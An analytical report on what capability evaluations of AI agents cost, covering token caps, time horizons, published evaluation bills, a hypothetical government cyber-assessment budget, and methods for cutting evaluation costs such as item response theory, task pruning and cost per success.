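A high token cap doesn't always lead to a high bill, because many attempts end before reaching it. When agents got no feedback, only 8% of attempts on SWE-Bench Pro reached the 30-million-token cap, while 92% ended because the agent kept repeating its answer. On TerminalBench, 34% reached a 10-million-token cap. Raising the cap therefore costs more on TerminalBench, where the extra tokens are also more useful.

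Evaluators could instead divide the same budget among several shorter attempts and count the task as solved if any of them succeeds. McFadyen and colleagues compared one attempt using the whole budget with ten attempts using a tenth of it each. Ten attempts raised the score from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 67% to 70% on SWE-Bench Pro. Ten attempts did better there only when the total budget exceeded 23 million tokens, because each attempt needs a couple of million to make progress. On FrontierMath, the newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

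*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measures how agents' solutions to open-ended programming problems improve as the agents use more tokens. The solutions improve quickly at first, but a single long attempt eventually does worse than a series of fresh attempts using the same total number of tokens. Past human contestants, by contrast, kept improving at an increasing rate.

### How newer models use a larger budget

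McFadyen and colleagues separate the progress between older and newer models into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two attempts. Reliability is how often it succeeds on those tasks, and efficiency is how many output tokens a solution takes. The table shows the estimated change from the oldest model to the newest on tasks of average difficulty. For efficiency, it includes only tasks that every model solved, since newer models also solve harder tasks that naturally take more tokens. (The percentages for efficiency are arithmetic from their regression results.)

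| Test | Reach | Reliability | Output tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's short cyber tasks | +49 points | +22 points | −60% |
| FrontierMath | +63 | +61 | too few shared tasks |
| TerminalBench | +25 | +15 | −39% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | +22 | no clear change |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | +10 | −22% |
| HealthBench | +10 | no clear change | −37% |

Newer models thus tend to solve an old task with fewer output tokens, and more of their attempts succeed. Rerunning an old suite could become cheaper if token prices stay the same. Testing costs rise because evaluators add longer tasks and raise the token cap to see how far the new models can get, and failed attempts on the hardest tasks can reach that cap. Output is also only a small part of the tokens an agent processes, so costs don't fall in proportion to the savings in the table.

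Progress isn't uniform. According to AISI, newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

The evidence is mixed on whether newer models gain more from each additional token. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models' scores rose more steeply with the token budget on the cyber tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but they found little or no such trend on the other three tests in the table. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that scores at any given budget have risen over time, as has the largest budget that models can use productively, but it finds no consistent trend in the gain per token. Both sets of results suggest that an old cap will eventually be too low for new models, but they don't support a general rule about how quickly the gain per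 token improves.

### How the cap moves the time horizon

If a token cap cuts off the longest tasks first, it also lowers the measured time horizon. For its short cyber tasks, AISI estimates an 80% horizon, which is the task length at which a model succeeds four times out of five. For one recent model, the horizon rose from about 40 minutes with a cap of 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. For the strongest models, it rose from about 2 hours to 14.

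Evaluators can see this without running separate attempts at each cap. AISI calculates the horizon at a lower cap by counting any success that took more tokens than the cap allows as a failure. One set of attempts at 50 million tokens therefore gives results for every lower cap, provided that agents would not have worked differently with fewer tokens available.

The token cap rose 20-fold and the horizon sevenfold. If tokens had been the only obstacle, the power law predicts that the horizon would have risen 20- to 72-fold. So most of the tasks beyond 14 hours must be difficult for some other reason, or agents must need far more than the minimum number of tokens to succeed at them 80% of the time. The 14-hour estimate is uncertain because AISI's suite has very few tasks of that length.

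The token cap also affects how fast AI appears to improve. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, AISI had estimated that time horizons on its cyber tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Among models from the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. The Decoder gives the doubling times as 40–50 days with the larger cap and 67–91 days with the smaller one. A regulator will therefore underestimate progress by keeping the cap fixed to make results comparable from year to year, and overestimate it by raising the cap without rerunning the older models.

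These trends roughly indicate how quickly budgets would have to grow to keep up with the longest tasks models can do. If horizons double every 4.7 months, the power law implies that the minimum number of tokens for a task at the horizon grows by a factor of 3.5 to 6 each year. If they double every 45 days, the factor is about 50 to 280. The first range may already be too low, but the second is a weak basis for planning because it extrapolates from a few models over one year, in a suite that is running out of long tasks.

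### Longer tasks or more tokens per hour of work

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) gives two reasons why token use can grow. Agents may be completing larger tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them. Or they may be using more tokens for the same amount of work, which raises their cost as a share of the human cost. Redwood, an AI safety non-profit, uses the term "inference scaling" only for the second case.

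Suppose a person earns $100 an hour and an agent does a two-hour task for $10, or 5% of the human cost. If a newer agent does a 16-hour task for $80, it costs eight times as much to run but still 5% of the human cost. Agents could improve this way many times and still be cheaper than people. If the newer agent instead costs $800, or 50% of the human cost, another improvement of this kind would make agents more expensive than people.

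AISI's figures allow a rough division between the two. With 2.5 million tokens for a two-hour task, the agent has 1.25 million tokens per hour of human work. With 50 million tokens for a 14-hour task, it has 3.6 million. So the 20-fold increase in the cap consists of a sevenfold increase in task length and a 2.9-fold increase in tokens per human hour. On these tasks, most of the growth comes from longer work, though part of it is inference scaling in Redwood's sense. (This uses the caps, and actual use may be lower.)

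Redwood suspects that most of the progress in 2025 came from completing larger tasks at a similar share of the human cost. Its charts illustrate this with invented data, so they aren't evidence for it. The power law offers some support, since an exponent of 1 or less means the minimum number of tokens per human hour doesn't rise with task length.

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford is more pessimistic in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025). He used a METR chart that shows how agents' time horizons grow with spending to calculate an "hourly" cost for each model. This is the cost of a task at the model's time horizon, divided by the hours a person would need for it. He then marked each model's sweet spot, where the hourly cost is lowest, and its saturation point, where a 10% increase in cost extends the horizon by only 1%.

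At the task lengths where they were cheapest per hour, the models ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for the human engineers in the chart. Hourly costs rose on longer tasks. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 reached $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord calls this moderate evidence that part of the growth in METR's time horizons comes from spending that cannot keep rising at the same rate.

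The evidence for those numbers is thin. Ord read them off a chart of a few models, all now old, and he warns that the prices for OpenAI's models may be several times too high because METR estimated them from o1. AISI's cyber tasks also give a much lower hourly cost. At the average price AISI paid with Opus 4.6, 50 million tokens cost about $43, or $3 per hour for a 14-hour task. A model five times as expensive would cost about $15 per hour.

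Ord and Redwood disagree less than they seem to, because they emphasise different parts of the same curve. Redwood expects agents' costs to grow roughly in line with task length at first and much faster once a model nears its limit. In a reply posted under *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ord says costs rise even more slowly in the early part than Redwood assumes. By his reading of the chart, some models' horizons there grow as the fifth power of spending or faster.

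Evaluators who want to find a model's limit have to pay for the expensive tasks that a business can avoid by giving agents only the work they do well. METR, for example, keeps its agents running until their performance has levelled off, and sometimes spends many times more than it takes to reach that plateau. Evaluation costs can therefore rise steeply even if Redwood is right that ordinary use of agents stays cheap relative to human work.

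### Elapsed time as a second limit

Using more machines allows more attempts at once but doesn't make any single attempt faster, because the steps of an attempt happen one after another. Even an evaluator with unlimited money would therefore have to wait for the results. The table is calculated from the earlier assumptions of 500 new tokens and 25 seconds per step, with compaction at 130,000 tokens.

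| Token budget | Steps | Time for one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 100 | 42 minutes |
| 10 million | 200 | 1.4 hours |
| 50 million | 730 | 5 hours |
| 100 million | 1,450 | 10 hours |
| 1 billion | 14,300 | 4 days |

With two weeks before a model's release, an institute could fit in only three rounds of four-day attempts, though each round could include as many attempts in parallel as its machines and the provider's rate limits allowed. If the institute found a fault in the scaffold in the first round and used the second to check the repair, it would have only one round left for the measurement. Long attempts therefore leave little time for tuning, even when there is money for it.

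In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) describes the same problem for AI systems in general. Ord estimates that if a model needs 100 times as much computing for each task, a developer with a fixed number of chips can run only 1% as many copies, or the model may work 100 times more slowly.

Token counts are a poor substitute for measuring how long a run takes. In *DecompGym* (2026), which tests how well agents design methods for splitting up large optimisation problems, models that used more tokens tended to take longer, but the rank correlation across 11 models was only 0.47. Providers run models at different speeds, and agents may spend much of their time waiting for other programs to finish.

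A time limit can therefore distort a comparison between models. TerminalBench sets a limit for each task, from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours, with a median of 15 minutes. An agent on a slow service completes fewer steps in that time than the same agent on a fast one, so it may score lower. A token cap avoids this problem but doesn't limit how long the test takes, so evaluators often need both limits and should report which one ended each attempt. Few currently do. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 published sources of results for these tests and found that 69% gave no token limit and 77% gave no time limit.

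## What whole evaluations have cost and how the total is moving

Published costs for capability evaluations range from 12 cents to more than $220,000. The lowest figure is for one pass over SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, in which a very cheap configuration attempted each problem once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, accounts for the highest, with repeated attempts at 68 unsolved math problems.

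### Higher bills and lower scores

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's attempts cost $1.84 on average, but the cost varied widely between its nine test sets. Kapoor and colleagues paid an average of $13 for a pass over ScienceAgentBench, which has 102 data-analysis tasks, and more than $450 for a pass over Online Mind2Web, which has 300 web tasks. They left Claude Opus 4.1 out of Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000, half the cost of the entire project.

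*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that the most expensive single pass cost $2,829 before any saving from caching. That pass was on GAIA, a set of questions that require web research. The overview also cites a second count, by Franck Ndzomga, of $46,000 for 242 passes, or $190 each. It calls this count independent, although Ndzomga is one of the leaderboard's authors. These figures cover only computing, not the salaries of the people who built the system.

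More expensive passes often scored lower. The table compares passes over the same tests, mostly using figures from the leaderboard's website, Princeton University's *HAL*.

| Test | Cheaper pass | More expensive pass |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 74.5% for $178 | o3: 28.5% for $2,828 |
| Online Mind2Web | GPT-5: 42.3% for $171 | Claude Sonnet 4: 40.0% for $1,577 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Claude Opus 4.5: 77.8% for $87 | Claude Opus 4.1: 51.1% for $412 |
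| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 72.0% for $464 | Claude Opus 4.1: 68.0% for $1,351 |
| SciCode | o4-mini: 9.2% for $1.74 | o3: 9.2% for $111 |

These are extreme pairs, and some of the differences in score mean little. SWE-bench Verified Mini has only 50 tasks, so four percentage points is a difference of two tasks. But the pattern also holds across the whole leaderboard. Kapoor and colleagues plotted accuracy against cost and identified the configurations that could be beaten on accuracy only by spending more. The most expensive model was among them on only one of the nine test sets. In 21 of 36 comparisons, a higher reasoning setting did not improve accuracy.

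On six of the nine test sets, however, models that used more tokens tended to be more accurate. Dollar cost is a worse guide than token use because list prices differ so much. Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens, compared with $1.25 for GPT-5 and $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The leaderboard is therefore no reason to cut token budgets, but it does show that a large bill is poor evidence of a thorough test.

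### Twelve passes with one model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions, in which an agent must discover the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the cost of testing Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in two scaffolds. In the Standard scaffold, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter scaffold also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long histories.

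| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% for $37,317 | 98.4% for $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

The twelve passes cost about $358,500 in total, nearly nine times as much as the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (arithmetic). All twelve used the same model, because the testers wanted to know how its settings and scaffold affected the score.

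In the Standard scaffold, low effort cost 46% more than maximum effort and scored 17.5% instead of 62.7%. In the Provider Adapter scaffold, the cost fell with every increase in effort. A model that reasons longer before each move probably works out the rules sooner, so it needs fewer moves and calls. Astra also used 49% fewer tokens in Provider Adapter, the better scaffold, on games it solved at the same effort in both.

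ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, according to a note on the page. All twelve Astra passes cost more than that. For the human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and paid them $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. If each person came once, the sessions cost about $57,500 before bonuses, less than a sixth of the cost of the Astra passes.

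### Paying for failed attempts

On very hard tasks, nearly all the money can go on attempts that fail. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave five models one attempt at each of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or helped to popularise. Bloom selected them from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. An attempt ended when the agent had proved or disproved the conjecture, spent $300 or worked for 72 hours. Testing one model could therefore cost at most $20,400 (68 × $300), and testing all five at most $102,000.

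Astra solved two conjectures within the limits, for $218 and $247, in 15 and 16 hours. The other four models solved none, at a cost of up to $81,600. This is weak evidence that Astra is better at mathematics. If two equally able models had solved two of the problems between them, one model would have solved both about half the time.

Astra's pass also cost more than planned. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices yet, so the software that tracked spending used the prices of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high. Attempts that stopped at the $300 limit had actually cost $545–572. Astra also disproved a third conjecture, for $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom left that result out of the score. If the other 65 attempts all reached the limit, the pass cost $36,000–38,000. The researchers' figure of roughly $20,000 seems to count each attempt only up to $300. An institute that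 tests a model before its release can easily face the same problem of unpublished prices.

Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, many with larger budgets. Including the first pass, the roughly 200 completed attempts cost more than $220,000, and Astra solved five conjectures at least once.

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
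| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The 14 successful attempts cost $4,566 together, about 2% of the total. The rest went to failed attempts, including 172 at 56 conjectures that Astra never solved. The total comes to $44,000 for each of the five solved conjectures. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate about $10,000 per solution by dividing the $300 limit by the 3% success rate in the benchmark run.

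The later attempts cost at least $180,000 and added only two conjectures to those Astra had solved in its first pass. But Astra solved conjectures 74 and 126 every time, which is much better evidence of ability than one success on each.

Grading cost very little because the agents had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A comparable test called First Proof accepted ordinary written proofs, so 30 experts had to review 39 submissions. But Lean shifts some of the cost from grading to writing the proof. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that took 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on. An agent could therefore find a correct argument and still exhaust its $300 budget before writing an acceptable proof.

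The number of usable problems is also falling quickly. By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Epoch plans to leave out solved problems when a model's training data could contain their solutions. For a model trained after that date, 51 problems would remain, and a pass would cost at most $15,300.

### The price of a finished task

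Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, combines several tests into an Intelligence Index and publishes what each model costs to test. In April 2026, three models had the same score, but testing cost about $900 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, about $1,200 for GPT-5.5 at medium effort and $4,800 for Claude Opus 4.7 at maximum effort (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

The price per token explains only part of such differences. When OpenAI introduced Astra, it charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 2.5 times the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol at the time. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that a task on the index cost only about 60% more with Astra at maximum effort, because Astra used fewer tokens. Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's leading model that month, reached the same score as Astra but used almost three times as many output tokens and cost $7.63 per task,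 compared with $3.26 for Astra.

The difference between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol almost disappears if an evaluator counts only finished tasks. The table uses the company's separate index for programming agents, which averages results from three tests. The last line is calculated by treating that average as a success rate.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million output tokens | $20 | $50 | 2.5 |
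| Cost per task | about $6.17 | $7.09 | 1.15 |
| Average score | 55% | 62% | 1.13 |
| Cost per success | $11.21 | $11.44 | 1.02 |

A company choosing a programming agent should care most about the last line. An institute's bill depends on the second line, because the institute has to pay for failed attempts too. Neither figure closely follows the price per token, so a few trial attempts with a new model are a much better basis for a budget.

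### A budget for a government assessor

Suppose a government institute wants to test how well one new model can attack computer systems, and its evaluation has three parts. The first is 96 short cyber tasks with five attempts at each, as in AISI's full suite. The second is ten attempts at a cyber range, the number AISI typically makes. The third is a hypothetical set of 20 tasks that would each take a person a week.

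| Part | Attempts | Price assumption | Token cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 short cyber tasks | 480 | $10 per attempt | $4,800 |
| One cyber range | 10 | $85 per attempt | $850 |
| 20 week-long tasks | 100 | 1 billion tokens per attempt, at $0.85 per million | $85,000 |
| Total | 590 | | $90,650 |

The $10 and $85 are AISI's costs per attempt, and the price of $0.85 per million tokens is derived from the $85. The week-long tasks account for 17% of the attempts and 94% of the token cost, so errors in the first two lines have little effect on the total. Even at $15.17, the higher of the two costs per task that AISI reports for Opus models, the short tasks would cost only $7,300.

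The institute has other expenses, for which the budget makes the following assumptions:

- **Machines and transcript checks:** an ordinary virtual machine costs $0.10 an hour, and the range's network costs $20 per attempt. A model reads every transcript at Opus 5.5's input price. This comes to about $5,000.
- **Staff:** adapting the scaffold, tuning it and reading 400 transcripts costs $41,000, the middle of the earlier estimates. With eight configurations, staff do the first two jobs once but read 400 transcripts for each configuration.
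- **Building:** the range costs $80,000 and each week-long task $16,000, twice the middle estimate for a 20-hour task. Ten models share the total of $400,000. The institute already owns the short tasks.

The table adds up these expenses for five cases. The higher price is five times the base price, roughly the ratio between the prices of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. Eight configurations could be two scaffolds, each tested with every combination of two reasoning settings and two token budgets.

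| | Short tasks and range only | All tasks | All tasks, higher price | All tasks, eight configurations | All tasks, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | $5,650 | $90,650 | $453,250 | $725,200 | $3,626,000 |
| Machines and transcript checks | $1,200 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Staff | $41,000 | $41,000 | $41,000 | $181,000 | $181,000 |
| Share of building | $8,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
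| **Total** | **$55,850** | **$176,650** | **$539,250** | **$986,200** | **$3,887,000** |
| Largest item | Staff, 73% | Tokens, 51% | Tokens, 84% | Tokens, 74% | Tokens, 93% |

Without the week-long tasks, most of the budget would go to staff, because tokens for the short tasks and the range would cost only $28,250 even at the higher price. Adding the week-long tasks makes tokens the largest item, and the total then depends mostly on the model's price and the number of configurations.

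The assumption of 1 billion tokens per attempt is the least certain, because it matches the heaviest use on MirrorCode and is far above the estimated minimum of 50–60 million for a 40-hour task. If the average attempt used 100 million, the week-long tasks would cost $8,500 instead of $85,000, and staff would again be the largest cost. The choice of model matters as much. At the developer's advertised prices, running the full 100 billion tokens with DeepSeek V4-Pro would cost about $1,200.

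Other plausible changes would raise the total. At the 1% hourly failure rate from the earlier example, these four-day attempts would need about 73% more tokens, raising the cost of the week-long tasks to $147,000. Tuning runs on long tasks would add $850 per attempt.

Human baselines would cost another $283,000, or $28,000 for each of the ten models, if six people each spent 40 hours on every week-long task at METR's average of $59 an hour. If the institute built everything for a single model, building would cost $400,000, three-quarters of the total of about $537,000 for all tasks at the base price.

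Even with this budget, the results are imprecise. With the variances from Miller's example, 20 tasks with five attempts each give a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. A single attempt per task would cost $17,000 in tokens and give a margin of 22 points. The institute spends another $68,000 on the four extra attempts per task, which narrow the margin by seven points and help it learn which tasks the model can solve reliably.

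### Why old tests get cheaper and new ones cost more

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al.) estimates that the price of a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, but finds that the cost of running benchmarks at the frontier rises by a factor of 3 to 18 each year.

Both can be true because the first tracks the price of getting a fixed result from the cheapest model that can achieve it, while the second tracks the price of testing the newest models, which evaluators run at high reasoning settings and on harder tests. Suppose a frontier run cost $10,000 last year. An evaluator could now get the same result for $1,000–2,000, but a run with this year's best model would cost $30,000–180,000, or 15 to 180 times as much.

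On the leaderboards, the price of reaching a given score can fall quickly. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 68% in August 2025 for $1,351. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released a month later, matched that score in the same scaffold for $506. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 was the cheapest model with a score above 50 among the results that Artificial Analysis (2026) highlighted, scoring 55 at $0.99 per task. By August, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 50 for about $0.028, according to a chart that the programmer Simon Willison describes. The price of scoring 50 probably fell by less than the gap between these two figures, because cheaper settings of GPT-5.5 may also have reached 50.

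On ARC Prize's tests, the cost per puzzle has fallen while the cost of a whole evaluation has risen. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 solved 75.7% of 100 visual puzzles from the first ARC-AGI test for $2,680, or $26.80 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). *Gemini Takes the Lead* reports that by early 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 77.1% on the harder second version for $0.96 per puzzle, a 28-fold fall in little more than a year. The third version replaced the puzzles with games, and Astra's best pass in the Standard scaffold cost $26,098. This is almost ten times the cost of the o3 run 21 months earlier, an average increase of about 3.7 times a year.

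The rise depends on which runs an analyst compares. OpenAI also had ARC Prize test o3 with 172 times as much computing. If the cost rose in proportion, that run cost about $461,000, far more than any single pass with Astra. Some older tests were expensive too. HELM, a 2022 Stanford test of language models, cost up to $10,926 per model in provider charges, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*.

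Testing Claude Opus models on the Intelligence Index has become more expensive, and longer reasoning seems to account for much of the increase. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* puts the cost of testing Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at $1,498. The Decoder reports $1,510 for the same model on version 4.0 of the index, so that revision hardly changed the cost. Five months after the release of Opus 4.5, testing Opus 4.7 at maximum effort cost $4,800, more than three times as much. Without reasoning, Opus 4.7 cost only about $1,000.

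Later the test itself seems to have become more expensive. In September 2026, version 4.3 of the index cost $3.26 per task with Astra. By November, after Artificial Analysis had introduced harder tests, its *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* listed $6.24 per task for the same model at the same token prices. Part of this increase may come from the method of calculation. In June the company divided the total cost by the number of tasks, whereas its *Comparison of Models* describes the November figures as weighted averages.

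Falling prices help regulators less than they help most customers, because regulators need results when a model is new. OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80% after its release, but an assessor who waited for the discount would have reported too late to influence the release. The newest models also have to be tested on the longest tasks and with the most settings.

The estimates by Gundlach and colleagues suggest roughly how the assessor's $90,650 token bill could change in a year. If the institute only wanted to know whether a cheaper model had reached the same scores on the same tasks, it would pay $9,000–18,000. Testing the new frontier models would cost between $272,000 and $1.6 million, a range too wide to plan with. In the cheaper case, the staff would still cost $41,000, because lower token prices don't reduce the time they need to adapt the scaffold and read transcripts.

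## Ways to lower the cost and what each gives up

Caching discounts make attempts cheaper without affecting the result. Most other savings come from running fewer tasks, making fewer or shorter attempts, or reusing the results of a run somebody has already paid for. These all lose some information, and how much that matters depends on whether the evaluator wants to rank models or find out if one of them can do something dangerous.

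### Cutting 14,000 questions to 100

Item response theory, the statistics behind school and university entrance exams, treats each answer as the result of the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. In its simplest form, the chance of a right answer is:

**P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a × θ − b)))**

Here θ is the model's ability, b reflects how hard the question is, and a measures how strongly the result depends on ability. If a and b are both 2, a model with an ability of 0 has a 12% chance of answering correctly. The chance rises to 50% at an ability of 1 and 88% at an ability of 2.

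In *tinyBenchmarks*, Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) used a version of the formula with several kinds of ability on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of about 14,000 questions. They worked out a and b for every question from the answers of models that had already taken the full test. Then they sorted the questions into 100 groups with similar values and kept one question from each, weighted by the size of its group. A new model answers only those 100 questions. Its answers give an estimate of θ, and the formula predicts how the model would have done on the rest. The estimated scores differed from the full scores by about two percentage points on average.

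Choosing the questions well explains only a small part of this 140-fold saving. For a model that gets 70% of the questions right, a random sample of about 330 would also be off by two points on average, based on standard sampling error. Careful selection therefore reduces the number of questions needed by a factor of about 3. The remaining factor of about 42 comes from accepting a less precise score than 14,000 questions would give.

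HELM, the Stanford test that cost up to $10,926 per model, had the same surplus. In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) cut its computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and kept nearly the same ranking. Their method, Flash-HELM, estimates a new model's rank from a few questions and runs more only if the model seems to belong near the top. This would reduce the highest cost to $55–109.

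The ranking held up under the cuts partly because it was never very precise. Even when Perlitz and colleagues used all the questions, models ranked next to each other often swapped places, and HELM could not reliably identify the best one. They also found that using fewer questions from each subject did little harm, but dropping whole subjects made the results much less reliable.

### Why agent suites shrink less

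Agent suites have only dozens or hundreds of tasks, so far fewer can be cut. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) tested one rule on eight suites: keep only the tasks that were solved in 30–70% of earlier attempts. The rule is based on item response theory, in which the information one attempt gives about an agent's ability is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the agent's probability of solving the task. That product is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.21 at 30% or 70%, and only 0.02 at 2% or 98%.

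The rule removed 44–70% of the tasks, which cuts the cost of testing by a factor of 1.8 to 3.3 if every task costs the same. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* gives the factor as 2 to 3.5. TerminalBench shrank from 89 tasks to 39, and Online Mind2Web from 300 to 95, which saved about $189 per agent. Across the six suites with cost data, the saving was about $447 per agent.

Another obstacle is that success on one agent task only weakly predicts success on another. The average correlation between tasks was 0.03 on Online Mind2Web and 0.30 on TerminalBench, so a few tasks cannot represent the whole benchmark the way 100 questions represented MMLU. The scaffold also affects which tasks an agent solves, and new scaffolds keep appearing.

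Rankings from the middling tasks still closely matched those from the full suite. The rank correlation, where 1 means an identical order, averaged 0.94 and never fell below 0.87. With randomly chosen tasks, it sometimes fell to 0.54.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports a larger saving. Using only 15 tasks from each test set cut the cost by an estimated 82%, with a rank correlation of 0.932. But that ranking uses each model's average over several test sets, so it is based on many more than 15 tasks. The saving would probably be smaller for a ranking of one skill, such as breaking into networks.

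*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* finds no general method for lowering the cost of tests in which the agent trains models. An evaluator can shorten the training or drop tasks, but then the test covers less.

### A ranking doesn't show whether a model is dangerous

Suppose an institute has 100 cyber tasks, and no earlier model has solved the hardest 20. A new model solves 10 of those 20. This is the result a regulator most needs to hear about, but the 30–70% rule would have removed all 20 tasks because their past success rate is zero. The new model would probably rank first on the remaining tasks whether it could solve 10 of the 20 or none.

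Ndzomga found that the rule works mainly because it drops the hardest tasks, which do little to distinguish existing agents. When he kept only the hardest tasks, the rank correlation fell to 0.64.

Predicted scores also lost far more accuracy than predicted rankings. With the best selection method for each suite, Ndzomga found that the reduced suites predicted 90% of the variation in full scores when he held out one agent at a time, but 65% for agents with an unfamiliar scaffold and 54% when he held out a random fifth of the agents. A regulator who has set a limit at, say, 50% of tasks solved needs accurate scores, not just rankings.

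Ndzomga says the rule is unsuitable for claims about absolute capability, but he also argues that such claims are unreliable even with a full suite, because the tasks are rarely a fair sample, some graders accept wrong answers, and the scaffold affects the score. These faults distort rankings less, because many of them affect all agents alike. This is a good argument for reduced leaderboards, but it doesn't help a regulator who has to decide whether a particular model is too dangerous to release and would learn little from its rank.

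An evaluator also has to run 5 to 10 agents on the full suite before the rule's selection of tasks is usable, and about 15 before it is stable. A sudden jump in capability can make the selection obsolete, so Ndzomga recommends a full run whenever one occurs. Frontier assessors deal mostly with such jumps, so they would often have to pay for the full suite. On SciCode, only about four of 65 tasks fell in the middle range, too few for the rule to work.

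### The budget at which successes are cheapest

An evaluator can keep all the tasks but stop each attempt sooner. Cost per success, a measure that Irregular proposed, helps to decide when to stop. The table shows how cost per success changes with the spending cap in an invented example of 100 attempts at one hard task. Each attempt ends when it succeeds or reaches the cap, and each success comes when spending is halfway between one cap and the next.

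| Cap per attempt | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success | Cost of each extra success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 1 | $498 | $498 | |
| $10 | 8 | $975 | $122 | $68 |
| $20 | 20 | $1,835 | $92 | $72 |
| $40 | 26 | $3,375 | $130 | $257 |
| $80 | 28 | $6,295 | $225 | $1,460 |

Raising the cap lowers the cost per success as long as each extra success costs less than the average so far. In this example, that is true up to $20. Above $20, most of the extra money goes to attempts that fail anyway.

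AISI uses the spending cap with the lowest cost per success mainly to avoid overstating what a success costs. With a cap of $80 per attempt, an evaluator would report $225 per success, but an attacker who stopped each attempt at $20 would pay only $92. The $20 cap is still too low for measuring capability, since it misses eight of the 28 successes.

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* gives two real cases. On a challenge involving misused cryptography, a model succeeded in 1.7% of attempts at $3.81 each, or $224 per success. On one involving movement through a network, it succeeded in 4.16% of attempts at $40.18 each, or $965 per success. Many criminals could afford either sum, but a reader who saw only the percentages might conclude that the model was harmless.

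In the second case, the successful attempts cost $7.15 on average. If none of them had cost more than $10, a $10 cap would have kept them all and cut the cost per success to about $240 (arithmetic). These figures are uncertain because the success rate is so low. A rate of 4.16% matches one success in 24 attempts, and if that was the sample, the 95% interval for the cost per success runs from about $200 to $5,400.

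Irregular suggests setting the cap by what the relevant attackers could afford, plus a margin because they may have better tools than the evaluator. It also recommends that evaluators report how much they spent on tasks the model never solved, since failure after $10,000 is much stronger evidence of inability than failure after $2. By the earlier rule for repeated failures, if a few dozen or more attempts all fail, the evaluator can be 95% confident that a success costs at least about a third of the money spent, or roughly $3,300 after spending $10,000. This bound applies to the configuration and cap used in those attempts.

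Cost per success falls when token prices fall, even if the model hasn't changed, so Irregular advises reporting token counts too. The measure also matters less when an attacker cannot risk a failed attempt.

### Stopping once the answer is clear

Sequential testing reduces the number of attempts, not the tokens used in each one. The evaluator checks the results as they come in and stops when they are clear enough. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a classic method that compares two possible success rates by keeping a running score of how much better one fits the results than the other.

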